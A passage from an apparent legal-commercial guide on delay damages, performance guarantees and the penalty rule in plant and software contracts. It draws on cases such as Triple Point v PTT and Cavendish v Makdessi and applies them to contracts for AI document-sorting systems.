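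Tata also argued that its teams had slowed down because DBS's delays gave them spare time. The judge thought this was a strange strategy for a supplier that would later need to prove it could have been on time. Bristows' *TCS v DBS* advises suppliers to keep working at full speed and to record when they are ready.

### When the buyer causes the delay

Suppose a plant is due on 1 June, the buyer hands over the site three weeks late, and the contract doesn't allow an extension for late access. The contractor finishes on 1 August. In England and other common-law countries, the buyer may get no liquidated damages at all, even for the 40 days of delay that were the contractor's own fault.

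Under the prevention principle, courts will not let a buyer delay the contractor and then charge the contractor for being late. They also will not write a new date into the contract, so the contractor only has to finish within a reasonable time, and the buyer must prove how long that was and what it lost by waiting longer. If the contract also makes liquidated damages the buyer's only remedy, the buyer may recover nothing. McNair therefore suggests a fallback clause that lets the buyer claim its proven losses, up to the limits that would have applied to liquidated damages.

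The extension clause is at least as valuable to the buyer as to the contractor. With a clause covering late access, the completion date in the example would have moved to 22 June, and the buyer could have charged for the 40 days after that. McNair thinks trying to exclude the prevention principle by contract is risky, because the principle's legal basis is unclear and courts have applied it even where it did not seem to fit.

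### When both sides cause the delay

Often each side has done something that would have delayed the plant by itself. McNair's example is a strike by the contractor's workers during which the buyer fails to approve some drawings. Many contracts don't cover this, and each side tends to assume that the silence favours it. There are three common rules. Suppose the overlap lasts ten days and the rate is $400,000 a day:

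| Rule for overlapping causes | Extension | Contractor owes |
|---|---|---|
| No extension | 0 days | $4 million |
| Full extension | 10 days | Nothing |
| Shared according to responsibility, here 60% buyer and 40% contractor | 6 days | $1.6 million |

McNair favours giving no extension. The striking workers could not have used the drawings, so an extension would give the contractor a windfall from the buyer's mistake. But the case for an extension is almost as strong, because without approved drawings the workers could not have built much even without the strike.

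A better argument for the rule is that a buyer may delay its own work for good reason. If the plant is behind schedule, the buyer may put off paying for the pipeline that will connect it. Under a contract that doesn't deal with overlapping causes, the contractor could then claim an extension because the pipeline hasn't been built.

Sharing the delay can be arbitrary, even though it seems fair. If the buyer can't provide the site and a union has barred the contractor from working there, either cause alone would account for the whole delay. McNair suspects that a judge would divide the delay equally or blame the buyer. He also thinks sharing suits only contracts where someone independent decides the shares, and the Silver Book has no neutral Engineer to do this.

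### Triple Point v PTT

The leading English case on delay damages when a contractor never finishes the work concerns a software contract. PTT, Thailand's state-owned oil and gas company, hired the American firm Triple Point in February 2013 to supply a system for trading commodities. The first phase, priced at $6.92 million, was to replace PTT's existing software within 460 days. A second phase would cover new kinds of trade. PTT would pay as Triple Point reached milestones.

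The UK Supreme Court's *Triple Point Technology, Inc. v PTT Public Company Ltd* (2021) quotes the contract's main terms. Triple Point owed 0.1% of the value of the "undelivered work" per day of delay, from the due date "up to the date PTT accepts such work". A separate clause capped its total liability at the price it had received, except for liability for fraud, negligence, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

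Triple Point finished the first two stages 149 days late, and PTT paid $1,038,000 for them. Triple Point then asked for further payments, but PTT refused because Triple Point had not reached the next milestones. Triple Point stopped work in May 2014 and never finished the rest. PTT terminated the contract in March 2015. Triple Point sued for its unpaid invoices, and PTT counterclaimed for damages.

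The first two stages produced delay damages of $154,662, which is 0.1% of $1,038,000 for each of the 149 days. The unfinished work produced another $3,304,616, according to vLex's *Liquidated Damages On Work Never Completed*. PTT's losses from the termination, including the cost of a replacement system, were larger. The trial judge put them at about $10.5 million, as PTT's barrister reports (Howells, in *Triple Point Technology Inc v PTT Public Company Limited*). Three courts then came to three different results:

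| | Trial, 2017 | Court of Appeal, 2019 | Supreme Court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay damages for unfinished work? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the cap cover delay damages? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did careless breach of contract lift the cap? | No | No | Yes |
| PTT's damages | $4.5 million | $1.04 million | Just over $14.5 million |

The first disagreement was about the words "up to the date PTT accepts such work". The Court of Appeal took them to mean that the clause applied only to work that Triple Point completed and PTT accepted. The court raised the point itself at the hearing, as Gidwani's *Triple Point* explains, and relied on a little-known case from 1913. PTT could still claim its actual losses from delays to other work, but it would have to prove them.

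The decision alarmed construction lawyers, who had long assumed that delay damages build up until termination and remain payable afterwards. The Supreme Court unanimously restored that rule. Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, said that parties agree on these damages so that the buyer does not have to work out its loss. Lord Leggatt said that under the Court of Appeal's reading, a contractor that was already late could avoid paying delay damages by never finishing the work. Delay damages now normally run until termination, after which the buyer must prove its losses, unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

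The trial judge had held that the liability cap did not cover delay damages, as they were one of the contract's "specific remedies". Both higher courts disagreed, because the clause limited Triple Point's "total liability". In the Court of Appeal, PTT's other losses had already used up the $1,038,000 cap, so it recovered nothing for delay, not even the $154,662 for the stages Triple Point had finished (Glovers' *Liquidated damages*).

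Most of the money therefore depended on the exception for negligence. The trial judge had found that Triple Point's carelessness caused all the delay. But she and the Court of Appeal thought "negligence" meant only a separate civil wrong outside the contract. They reasoned that the exception would otherwise remove the cap for careless work, which the cap was mainly there to cover. Two of the five Supreme Court judges agreed. The majority gave the word its ordinary legal meaning, which includes breaking a contractual promise to take care, noting that nobody had offered a realistic example of the separate wrong. Lady Arden added that the cap still had a purpose, because Triple Point could break some of its promises without being careless, such as its promise to meet a list of software functions.

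That distinction matters for an AI guarantee because a supplier that promises a measured accuracy can miss it despite working carefully, and under a clause like PTT's the cap would then apply. PTT's cap was also a poor one for a buyer because it depended on the amount paid so far. PTT had rightly refused to pay for unfinished work, so the cap was only 15% of the first-phase price. A buyer that pays by milestone should tie the cap to the agreed price instead.

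### Dates for AI systems

PTT's system did not involve AI, but the case shows that the delay clause needs little change for software. The standard conditions for information systems in a tender on MTender, Moldova's public procurement portal, include an "Operational Acceptance Time Guarantee". Courts enforce dates in software contracts strictly when the parties have made them essential. The High Court found that Rolls-Royce Motor Cars was justified in terminating its contract with the software firm Topalsson, which had delivered one milestone 11 days late and missed others. The binding dates came from a revised plan that the parties had agreed after the tender (RPC's *Terminating software agreements when they fail to deliver software deliverables on time* (2023)). A buyer that reschedules an AI project should therefore record whether the new dates are binding.

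The buyer of an AI system usually has more to do before delivery than the buyer of a plant, so there are more ways for it to cause a delay. An agency that wants its incoming letters sorted has to provide at least the following:

| Buyer's duty | What to agree in advance | Grounds for an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Which letters, in what format and by when | The files arrive late or in another format |
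| Labelled examples | How many per category and who labels them | There are too few, or the labels contradict each other |
| Integration | Which records systems, with a test copy of each | The agency or its other vendors don't provide a working connection |
| Security approval | How many days the agency has to decide | The agency takes longer, unless the supplier's application was incomplete |

The labeled letters are to the AI system what feedstock is to a plant. Late delivery is easy to prove, but it is harder to prove that the labels were too inconsistent to use, especially after the supplier has trained a system on them. The contract could give the supplier ten days to inspect the labeled letters and object. After that, the supplier couldn't claim more time because of their quality.

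Integration often depends on a company that has no contract with the AI supplier. Tata blamed much of its delay on Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which hosted DBS's systems. The judge held DBS responsible only where DBS had broken its own contract with Tata. An AI supplier that depends on the agency's records vendor should therefore ask the agency to promise a working connection by a set date, whoever builds it. If the supplier's chosen model developer is late or withdraws a model, the supplier should normally get no extension, since the supplier can switch to another model.

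The agency has so many duties that it will probably miss one. If the contract has no extension clause, the agency could then lose its delay damages even if the supplier was months behind for other reasons. The supplier has good reason to refuse a contract that gives it no extension for overlapping delays. A workable compromise is the test that Tata had to meet, which gives the supplier more time only if it would have been ready had the agency not been late. The supplier could prove this by running its software on sample letters while it waits for the real ones.

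The agency has no sales to lose, so it would base its daily rate on other costs, such as wages for clerks who still sort the letters by hand and the licence for the old software. The rate should also exceed what the supplier gains by waiting. At the 47% quarterly price fall that Emberson and Roodman measured, a supplier that expects to spend $100,000 on the model in its first year, without switching models that year, could save about $47,000 by starting three months late. A rate of $500 a day would cost it only $45,500 over 91 days. The supplier would also wait longer for payment, which may be a stronger reason to finish.

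A delivery date matters much less for a subscription to a general model, because the developer already runs the model for other customers and can open an account within days of signing. If staff still can't use it six months later, the likely reason is that the agency hasn't finished its own security review or connected its records to the model. A date is useful only for work the seller has yet to do, such as building a promised feature or setting up the system.

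A delivery date can also make a commissioned system worse. Suppose a supplier owes $5,000 for each late day and nothing for errors. On the due date its system sorts 85% of letters correctly, and six more weeks of work would raise that to 95%. Those weeks would cost the supplier $210,000 in delay damages plus wages, so it will hand over the weaker system. A plant contractor has the same incentive, since according to McNair plants are often late because the contractor is still fixing their performance. But it can't hand over an underperforming plant if the plant must pass its tests first. A system that missorts 15% of letters still returns an answer for every letter, so it may look finished to an agency that hasn't tested it. Delay damages should therefore stop only when the system passes an agreed test at a minimum level, and the supplier should owe performance damages if the system meets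 that minimum but falls short of the guaranteed level.

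## How performance guarantees work in a plant

A contractor whose plant is late can pay for the delay and keep building. McNair describes three kinds of tests for the finished plant, covering function, emissions and performance. The plant normally has to pass the functional and emissions tests, but the contractor can pay compensation if it fails a performance test.

### The tests

Functional tests cover individual parts such as pumps, valves and pressure vessels. If a part fails, the contractor has to fix it before the plant can go on to the next stage.

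Emissions tests check whether the plant stays within its pollution and noise limits. The plant must normally pass them before handover, since a plant that breaks its permit may have to shut down. McNair recommends testing against the strictest limit the buyer faces, whether a regulator or a lender sets it.

Performance tests measure how much a plant produces and how efficiently. At a power station, the main quantities are the electrical output and the heat rate, the fuel energy needed for each unit of electricity, so a lower heat rate is better. Power Magazine's *Milestones on the road to commercial operation* describes a test of about four hours at full load, often with a run of about 100 hours to expose parts that fail early. Even 100 hours is too short to show how often a plant will break down over a year, so the sample clauses in McNair's *Position paper on performance liquidated damages*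 (2016) add a guarantee of availability, the share of time the plant is able to run, over 12 months of operation.

The same clauses require output, efficiency and emissions to be measured in a single test, so that the contractor can't tune the plant for high output in one test and low emissions in another. If the plant exceeds the emissions limits at full output, the contractor may reduce output until the plant meets them, as long as output stays above the minimum level. The contractor then pays performance damages for the lost output.

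### The guaranteed level and the minimum level

Under most power contracts, the buyer may reject a plant if its output is below 95% of the guaranteed output or its heat rate is above 105% of the guaranteed heat rate. The legal blog Climate Solutions Law gives the example of a solar farm with a guaranteed output of 98% of rated capacity and a minimum acceptable output of 93%.

The minimum should be the point at which the plant is only just worth having. Lenders and the plant's backers may disagree about where that is, because a lender is satisfied if the plant earns enough to repay the loan, while the backers also want a return on their own money.

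McNair's sample clauses for process plants lead to the following results:

| Test result | What the contractor must do | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | Modify the plant at its own cost and repeat the test | After two failed repeats, reject the plant, demand a replacement, terminate the contract or accept the plant at a lower price |
| Between the two levels | Modify and retest within an agreed period, or pay performance damages | Demand the damages from one month after the completion date |
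| At or above the guarantee | Hand over the plant | Certify completion |

Rejection is the harshest remedy. The contractor must repay everything it received for the plant and pay to dismantle it and clear the site. But rejection leaves the buyer with an empty site and customers to supply, so the buyer will often prefer another remedy. If it terminates the contract, it can hire another firm to finish the plant and charge the contractor the extra cost. If it accepts the plant as it is, the buyer's representative decides how much to take off the price.

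FIDIC's forms give similar choices, which *Quality Testing and Defects* (Perry, 2023) lists as a retest, a handover if the buyer asks for one, and rejection. McNair's clauses for power stations also let the buyer claim damages for a plant that performs below the minimum once delay damages have reached their cap. He notes that the rate of damages may be higher for such a plant.

A buyer can weaken its position by using the plant too soon. Under *Section X* (2025), the standard plant contract of the French public development bank AFD, a plant counts as complete once the buyer starts using it, and the contractor stops owing delay damages. Under McNair's clauses, however, using the plant never counts as accepting it.

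### The price of a shortfall

A plant that makes too little on its first day will probably make too little for as long as it runs. Performance damages are therefore usually a single payment equal to the present value of the income the buyer will lose. A dollar lost in ten years' time counts for less than a dollar lost today, because the buyer could invest today's dollar in the meantime. If L is the income lost in year t, after subtracting the costs the buyer avoids, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the plant's life in years, the damages are

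D = the sum, from t = 1 to T, of L / (1 + r)^t

If the loss is the same every year, this simplifies to

D = L × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

Suppose the $500 million plant from the earlier examples makes urea, with a guaranteed output of 2,000 tonnes a day and a minimum of 1,900. In the first test it makes 1,950. The buyer loses $175 on each missing tonne, after allowing for the gas it doesn't have to buy, and expects to run the plant for 320 days a year. The yearly loss is 50 × 320 × $175, or $2.8 million. Over 20 years at a discount rate of 8%, the present value of these losses is about $27.5 million.

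The parties do this calculation before they sign and write the result into the contract as a rate, here $550,000 for each tonne of missing daily output. After the test, they only have to multiply the shortfall by that rate. Climate Solutions Law describes a solar contract that charges $10,000 for each 0.1% of missing capacity, so a contractor whose farm reaches 96.8% against a guarantee of 98% pays $120,000. Efficiency needs a separate rate because a plant that makes all its urea but burns too much gas causes a different loss from one that makes too little.

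The rate also determines whether the contractor repairs the plant. Suppose a larger compressor would cure the shortfall for $10 million but take 30 days beyond the completion date to install. At $400,000 a day, the contractor would owe another $12 million for delay. The total of $22 million is less than the $27.5 million it would owe for the shortfall, so the contractor would install the compressor. If the work took 50 days, the total would be $30 million and the contractor would buy down the shortfall instead. When both rates match the buyer's real losses, the contractor makes the repair only if the repair and the delay together cost less than the shortfall would.

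Contractors often negotiate for less than that, though. Clifford Chance's *EPC performance guarantees and shortfall remedies* warns that they insist on rates or discounting periods that protect only the repayment of the debt. If the loan on the urea plant lasts ten years and the parties count only those years, the damages fall to $18.8 million, and the plant's backers bear the other $8.7 million. The contractor would then rather pay $18.8 million than spend $22 million on the compressor, even though the shortfall costs the buyer $27.5 million. The cap on performance damages can distort the choice in the same way if it is too low to cover the full gap between minimum and guaranteed performance.

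McNair argues that a contractor whose plant fails a performance test should normally get a chance to modify the plant and test it again. A contractor with only one attempt will build in more capacity than the plant needs and add a contingency for damages to its price, and the buyer pays for both. Retests use a lot of feedstock, and McNair would usually make the contractor pay for it because the plant failed the first time.

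### Improving the plant before or after handover

The buyer also has to decide who holds the plant while the contractor tries to improve it. McNair sets out two versions of the contract for this.

In the two-stage version, the stages are handover and the end of the defects period. The contractor keeps the plant until it meets the guarantee. Once the completion date has passed, either side can stop the work if the plant has met the minimum, and the contractor then pays performance damages for any remaining shortfall. The work also stops when delay damages reach their cap. After handover, the contractor repairs defects for another 12 months but cannot try again to improve its test result.

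The three-stage version adds a period for improvement between the other two stages. The buyer can take over the plant as soon as it passes the minimum, and the contractor then has 60 days to raise its performance. The contractor must first pay the damages it would owe on the current result, which are $27.5 million for the urea plant, or provide a bank guarantee for them. If the plant reaches 2,000 tonnes a day on the last day, the contractor gets this back, less compensation for the low output until then. A shortfall of 50 tonnes a day at $175 a tonne would cost it $525,000 over the 60 days. If the plant has improved but still falls short, the buyer returns a proportionate part of the security.

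The three-stage version suits a buyer that must start deliveries on a fixed date. It also suits a power station that runs only when demand is high, since the contractor can work on it while it is idle. Two stages are better for a buyer that has some freedom over the date and cares most about getting the best possible plant, or for one that can't spare the plant once it is running.

Both sides take some risk in the 60 days. The buyer has an absolute right to refuse a shutdown for modifications, so a contractor could lose its chance to improve the plant because urea prices are high and the buyer wants to keep producing. The contractor may also worry about getting its money back from a project company whose only asset is the plant. Clifford Chance says this worry can lead contractors to delay handover while they improve the test result. It describes an alternative in which the buyer waits until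 the improvement period ends to claim the full damages, and holds extra bonds or withholds payments as security. Daily damages cover the shortfall in the meantime.

The opposite problem occurs when a contractor pays and leaves even though a little more work would have brought the plant up to the guarantee. Clifford Chance suggests requiring a minimum number of repairs and retests before the contractor may buy down.

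### Making the measurement trustworthy

At $550,000 per tonne, a 1% error in the measured output of the urea plant is worth $11 million to one side or the other. Contracts therefore often refer to published test codes. The code for a whole power station is *Overall Plant Performance* (2015), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It applies only if engineers can determine all the heat that enters the plant and all the power that leaves it, correct the result to standard conditions, and keep the uncertainty within stated limits. It doesn't cover emissions or reliability, which need separate tests.

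The correction to standard conditions can decide whether a plant passes. Power Magazine's *How to conduct a plant performance test* uses the example of a 460-megawatt station whose guarantee is set for a humid day at 78°F (26°C) but which is tested on a dry winter day at 50°F (10°C). Cold air is denser, so a gas turbine produces more power in it. For a typical large turbine, a 3°F change in air temperature changes capacity by about 1%.

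If the whole station behaved like its turbine and humidity made no difference, the station should produce about 9% more on the winter day, or roughly 503 megawatts. A reading of 480 megawatts that day would correct to about 439 megawatts, only just above a 95% minimum, although the uncorrected figure would look like a comfortable pass. Corrections this large invite arguments about the formula. Power Magazine advises buyers and contractors to choose standard conditions close to the weather they expect at the site, to keep the correction small.

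Testers usually install their own freshly calibrated instruments and compare the readings with those from the plant's permanent meters. On a 460-megawatt plant, readings from a permanent meter accurate to 1% and a test meter accurate to 0.3% could differ by almost 6 megawatts without either meter being faulty.

Because no measuring instrument is perfect, the contract has to state the tolerance and who benefits from it. If the contractor may deduct 1% of the guaranteed output for measurement error, the urea plant's shortfall drops from 50 tonnes to 30, and the damages from $27.5 million to $16.5 million. McNair's clauses allow no tolerance beyond what the relevant test standard specifies.

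A plant can also pass a test by running harder than it can sustain. McNair's clauses forbid the contractor to exceed the limits in the manufacturers' warranties during a test, and an interrupted test normally restarts from the beginning. The parties also define steady running, so that the result reflects a rate the plant can maintain. According to Power Magazine, the most common mistake in testing is accepting a result that is too good. A station that beats its guarantee by 5% may have a faulty meter, or its turbine may be burning too hot, which wears out expensive parts.

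A plant can pass its performance tests without being ready for normal use, as happened at a power station in Colombia. Debris from the river kept clogging the cooling system, and the contractor got through the tests by reversing the flow of water to reduce the fouling. The plant later needed a different cooling design and major changes to its water intake. The buyer said the fixed price covered this work, while the contractor said the river had changed. They settled only after expensive expert evidence in arbitration.

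The parties usually agree on the detailed test procedure during construction, because it depends on the finished design. By then the buyer has paid for much of the plant and can't easily walk away from a disagreement. McNair therefore wants the contract to include guidelines for testing. The detailed procedure should specify at least the method, the instruments, the tolerances, the standard conditions and what counts as steady running.

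### The feedstock specification

A performance guarantee holds only for the feedstock described in the contract, much as the accuracy of a document-sorting system depends on the documents it receives. For a biogas plant, the description may cover the waste's solids, ammonia and chloride content, acidity and temperature. If the buyer supplies waste for the tests that doesn't match the description, the contractor has an excuse for a poor result.

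The contract can deal with this by adjusting the measured result, as it does for the weather. Contractors usually prefer a clause that treats the test as complete if the buyer can't provide enough feedstock. AFD comes close to this. If the contractor can't successfully complete the test within the agreed period for reasons it isn't responsible for, it has met its guarantee, and the buyer can't claim performance damages. But if the contractor can't proceed with the test because, for example, another contractor's pipeline isn't ready, the guarantee stays in force and the contractor gets more time. The buyer must also release payments that depended on the test, in return for a bank guarantee.

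Feedstock can also change over the life of the plant. If a gas field is likely to yield dirtier gas in later years, the buyer may want a guarantee of the plant's performance on that gas as well. McNair points out that such a guarantee is of little use unless someone can supply dirty gas for the test.

At the Araucaria plant in Brazil, the gas from a new pipeline was too poor in quality for the turbines, and burning it would have voided their warranties. The electricity company Copel, which had agreed to supply the fuel and buy the power, had a treatment system installed. The plant then met all its guarantees in a performance test on the treated gas. Copel still refused to pay for the plant's capacity, arguing among other things that the treatment system was unfinished and therefore unsafe. Despite the test results, the parties disagreed about whether the plant was ready for commercial operation.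 They eventually settled the dispute.

A contractor can also use the feedstock as an excuse for other problems. In Hull, in northern England, a contractor fell far behind on a plant that was to make energy from processed waste. It claimed extra time, arguing that the buyer's fuel didn't meet the specification, according to Allen & Overy's *Watts at stake when there's a delay?*. In *Energy Works (Hull) Ltd v MW High Tech Projects UK Ltd*, the judge, Pepperall (2022), found that the contractor's manager had told the buyer that the fuel was non-compliant while insisting to a subcontractor that it was "fine". He refused the extension and upheld the buyer's decision to terminate. The buyer was entitled to more than £117 million for the delay and termination, according to Keating Chambers' *Energy Works Hull v M+W* (2022).

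That case was about delay, but a contractor that fails a performance test could make the same argument. Pepperall relied much more on documents from the time than on witnesses' memories. A buyer would be wise to sample each delivery of feedstock and keep the results, since it may need them years later.

### When buy-down is the wrong remedy

Buy-down assumes that a slightly worse plant is worth slightly less. This is true of tonnage, because the buyer can sell 1,950 tonnes almost as easily as 2,000, but it is often false for quality. Clifford Chance warns that a quality guarantee may look suitable for buy-down even though, for many products, the buyer can't sell anything below a fixed standard.

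Suppose customers accept urea with up to 1% of some impurity, and the plant's product contains 1.2%. A contract that charges $1 million for each extra 0.1% would give the buyer $2 million, but the buyer couldn't sell any of the plant's output, which would cost it $112 million a year. The contract should make this guarantee pass or fail, so that the contractor has to keep working until the product meets the standard. If other customers would take the lower grade at a discount, the loss is measurable again and the parties could agree on a price for it.

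Some performance thresholds come from the law instead of the market. Climate Solutions Law notes that a biogas project's tax credits can depend on the quality of its gas. The credits may also require the plant to be in service by a certain date, which may leave the contractor no time for another attempt at meeting the threshold.

### Why a short test is enough

A test that lasts a few hours can settle the payment for 20 years of production only if the plant keeps performing much as it did in the test. Contractors therefore spend weeks or months tuning a plant before they test it. Perry explains that under FIDIC's form for projects where the contractor also operates the plant, the contractor may announce the performance tests only once the plant is stable. Parts wear out afterwards, but engineers can estimate roughly how quickly, and the availability guarantee and the defects period cover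 some of what they fail to predict.

Because a plant has few outputs, the parties can price almost any result between the minimum and the guarantee with one rate for tonnage and another for gas consumption. They also agree on the measuring instruments beforehand, so they are more likely to argue about the cause of a shortfall than its size. And because the product has a market price, they can put a money value on the 50 missing tonnes of urea.

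Construction contracts use a different method where one of these conditions is weaker. The output of a solar or wind farm depends on the weather over the whole year, so a few hours of testing reveal less about it. McNair says such projects need more testing after they start operating, under a guarantee of their actual output.

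## When courts enforce agreed damages

The buyer of the urea plant collects $27.5 million for its 50 missing tonnes only if a court would uphold the rate of $550,000 a tonne. Courts uphold most such rates, but judges in England, the United States and other common-law countries will not enforce a sum that punishes the seller instead of compensating the buyer, even if the seller took legal advice before agreeing to it.

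### The English penalty rule

The rule goes back to a type of bond common in the sixteenth century. Someone who promised to do a job also promised to pay a fixed sum, and the second promise lapsed if he did the job. If he didn't, the holder of the bond could sue for the whole sum, even if it was far more than he had lost. The Court of Chancery, which softened the harsher results of the ordinary law, treated the bond as mere security and let the holder collect only his real loss, with interest and costs. The ordinary courts later took over the rule and now refuse to enforce a penalty at all, so the buyer has to prove its loss as though the clause didn't exist.

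Judges justify this by saying that a buyer has a proper interest in performance, or in a fair substitute for it, but none in punishment. One objection is that two companies with good lawyers should be free to agree on whatever they like. The UK Supreme Court accepted much of this objection in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). The leading judgment describes the rule as an "ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice" and expresses doubt that modern judges would have invented it. The court kept the rule partly because almost every major Western legal system has a similar one, and partly because consumer law doesn't protect small businesses from such clauses.

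For the previous hundred years, English courts had worked from *Dunlop v New Garage* (1915). A garage that bought Dunlop's tyres had promised not to resell them below the list price, and to pay £5 for each one it did. The House of Lords upheld the clause, and one of the judges, Lord Dunedin, offered four tests for later cases:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach.
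- It is a penalty if the breach is a failure to pay money and the sum is larger than the debt.
- It is presumably a penalty if the same sum is due for serious and trivial breaches alike.
- It is not a penalty merely because nobody could estimate the loss precisely.

Lawyers called a sum that passed the *Dunlop* test a "genuine pre-estimate of loss", and came to assume that any other sum was a penalty. That assumption was hard to reconcile with *Dunlop* itself. A garage owed £5 for selling one tube a shilling too cheaply, though the sale caused Dunlop no direct loss. Lord Atkinson, another of the judges, upheld the sum because undercutting would eventually damage Dunlop's whole network of dealers.

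In 2015 the Supreme Court built its test on that broader reasoning. It heard *Cavendish* together with *ParkingEye v Beavis*, a dispute over an £85 parking charge. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Genuine pre-estimate and legitimate interests* reports that Mr Beavis overstayed the two free hours at a private car park by almost an hour. The overstay did not cost the operator £85, but the court upheld the charge because the operator had good reason to keep spaces free for other shoppers and to cover the scheme's running costs. A sum is now a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the other side perform.

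The change probably makes little difference to performance damages. The leading judgment adds that in a straightforward damages clause, the buyer's interest rarely goes beyond compensation, so Lord Dunedin's tests will usually still settle the matter. A charge per missing tonne, or per missing point of accuracy, is a very straightforward clause. A flat $100,000 charge whenever an AI system's accuracy fell below 95% would be hard to defend under the third test, because the same sum would be due at 94.9% as at 80%.

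The wider test could still help a public buyer whose interest doesn't appear in its accounts, such as a benefits agency that wants claimants paid on time. Judges also apply a strong presumption in favour of terms negotiated by well-advised parties of similar bargaining power. That presumption is weaker when an agency dictates its terms to a small AI supplier. Norton Rose Fulbright suggest writing the commercial reasons for the agreed sum into the contract, though a court may disregard them.

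### American and civil-law versions

Two American texts let the parties fix damages in advance, under nearly the same rule. The amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, and an unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state has enacted, covers sales of goods. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of judges' decisions, covers contracts generally and is more likely to guide courts when AI is sold as a service.

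The words "expected or actual" let the buyer justify the agreed sum in two ways. If the parties reasonably forecast that each lost point of accuracy would cost $20,000, a court can enforce the clause even if the true figure turns out to be $12,000. It can also enforce the clause if they had no basis for choosing $20,000 but the actual loss is close to that. Under the Restatement's commentary, a buyer can't collect a substantial sum for a breach that clearly caused no loss at all. English judges look only at what the parties could foresee when they signed.

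In many civil-law countries, judges adjust the agreed sum instead of striking it out. Under article 1231-5 of the French Civil Code, a judge may lower or raise an agreed penalty that is "manifestly excessive or derisory". The UK Supreme Court lists comparable provisions in Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, and one in Germany that applies only to non-commercial contracts. A buyer that sets its rate too high therefore loses only the excess in France, but the whole clause in England. In France, suppliers also risk having a token sum increased.

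### When nobody knows what an error costs

An AI supplier might argue that agreed damages can't work for its product because nobody knows how much loss an error causes. One misfiled letter wastes two minutes of a clerk's time, while another leaves a family without benefits for a month. On this view, any figure in the contract is invented, so it must be a penalty.

The supplier is right about the errors but wrong about the law, which supports agreed damages when losses are hard to estimate. Lord Dunedin's fourth test protects agreed sums in that situation, and under both American texts, difficulty of proof favours the clause. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *11.501 Policy* (2026) lets US federal agencies agree damages only if the loss would be difficult or impossible to estimate or prove. A contractor who challenges the sum must also show that it is unreasonable. A federal appeals court,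 quoted in the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals' *Red Bobtail Transportation* (2024), called this burden "an exacting one" when losses are uncertain, because it is hard to prove a forecast wrong if nobody can measure the loss.

A buyer with no sales to lose, such as a benefits agency, can still recover agreed damages. In *Clydebank Engineering* (1904), the House of Lords upheld damages of £500 a week for the late delivery of Spanish warships, although warships earn no income and the contract called the sum a "penalty".

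The third test is a more serious problem, because a flat charge per error treats the wasted two minutes and the missed benefits alike. But the test creates only a presumption, and the court upheld Dunlop's £5 charge despite it. Over thousands of letters, trivial and serious errors also average out, so a single rate can be a fair forecast of the total harm even though it is wrong for almost every letter. If a few categories, such as appeals against eviction, account for most of the harm, they should have their own rate.

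An agency still needs to set the figure carefully, for example by timing its clerks while they correct a few hundred misfiled letters, so that it can show a judge a forecast of its losses. Choosing $50 an error because the supplier would feel it comes close to admitting that the figure is a penalty.

### When a vague metric makes the clause void

A different objection is that words like "accuracy" are too vague to enforce. A term is void for uncertainty if a judge can't work out what the parties agreed, but English judges are reluctant to find this in a commercial deal. In *Hillas v Arcos* (1932), the House of Lords enforced a timber option that didn't state sizes or qualities, because they could be inferred from the parties' earlier dealings and trade practice. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), it refused to enforce an agreement to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms", because such terms varied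 widely and the parties hadn't chosen any. Under section 33 of the Restatement, terms are certain enough if they give a court a basis for identifying a breach and granting a remedy.

These principles suggest how courts would treat some clauses that an AI buyer might write:

| Clause | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "The system will sort 95% of letters into the correct category" | Enforceable. A judge can hear evidence about which letters the parties meant and who decides what is correct. |
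| "The system will be highly accurate", with $20,000 due for each point of shortfall | The damages fail, because there is no figure from which to count the shortfall. |
| "The parties will agree on an accuracy level after the trial period" | Unenforceable in England if they never agree, unless the contract gives a formula or names an expert to decide. |
| "95% on the test set in Schedule 3", where Schedule 3 is blank | Fails unless other evidence identifies the test set. |

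The third clause needs the most care, because a buyer may sensibly want to test the system before agreeing to a number. A fallback in the contract, such as a range within which an expert must choose the number, would keep the clause enforceable.

An accuracy promise that is too uncertain to enforce can harm the agency more than the penalty rule does. When a judge strikes out a penalty, the supplier's promise survives, and the agency can still claim damages for any loss it proves. But if the promise itself is void, the supplier owes no damages for missing the accuracy target because it has not breached the contract.

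Even so, an agency that has written a number into its contract should worry less about a court voiding the agreed damages than about losing a dispute over what the number means. Under the first clause, a judge might accept the supplier's view that the 95% covers only legible, typed letters. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.402-2 Performance incentives* addresses this risk by requiring federal contracts that tie pay to results to be "as specific as possible" about test conditions, instrument precision and data interpretation.

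### A price that varies with quality

The penalty rule covers only what a party owes for breaking a promise. Judges don't review the promise itself or the price paid for it, so a buyer may be able to avoid the rule by paying less for worse work instead of claiming damages.

*Cavendish* is the main English authority on when courts enforce agreed damages. Mr Makdessi and a partner sold Cavendish shares in the largest advertising group in the Middle East, which Mr Makdessi had founded, for up to $147.5 million, payable in instalments. A seller who later competed with the group would lose the last two instalments. Mr Makdessi kept helping a rival, which put up to $44 million at stake. Cavendish had no recoverable loss of its own, because any harm fell on the company whose shares it had bought.

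The Supreme Court enforced the clause. The leading judgment treated it as part of the price, because the business was worth less to Cavendish if Cavendish couldn't count on the founder's loyalty, and the two sides were better placed than a court to judge how much less. The judges saw no reason why a contract should not let someone earn part of his pay by keeping his promises. They also refused to extend the penalty rule to payments that don't depend on a breach, and gave as one example payments that vary with the "standard or speed of performance".

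Suppose an agency will pay $600,000 a year for a system that sorts 95% of its letters correctly. It could write the contract in two ways:

| | Damages clause | Price schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's promise | 95% accuracy | To run the system, with a minimum of 90% |
| Price | $600,000 | $600,000 at 95%, and $20,000 less for each point below |
| Result at 92% | Agency pays $600,000 and supplier owes $60,000 | Agency pays $540,000 |
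| Has the supplier broken the contract at 92%? | Yes | No |

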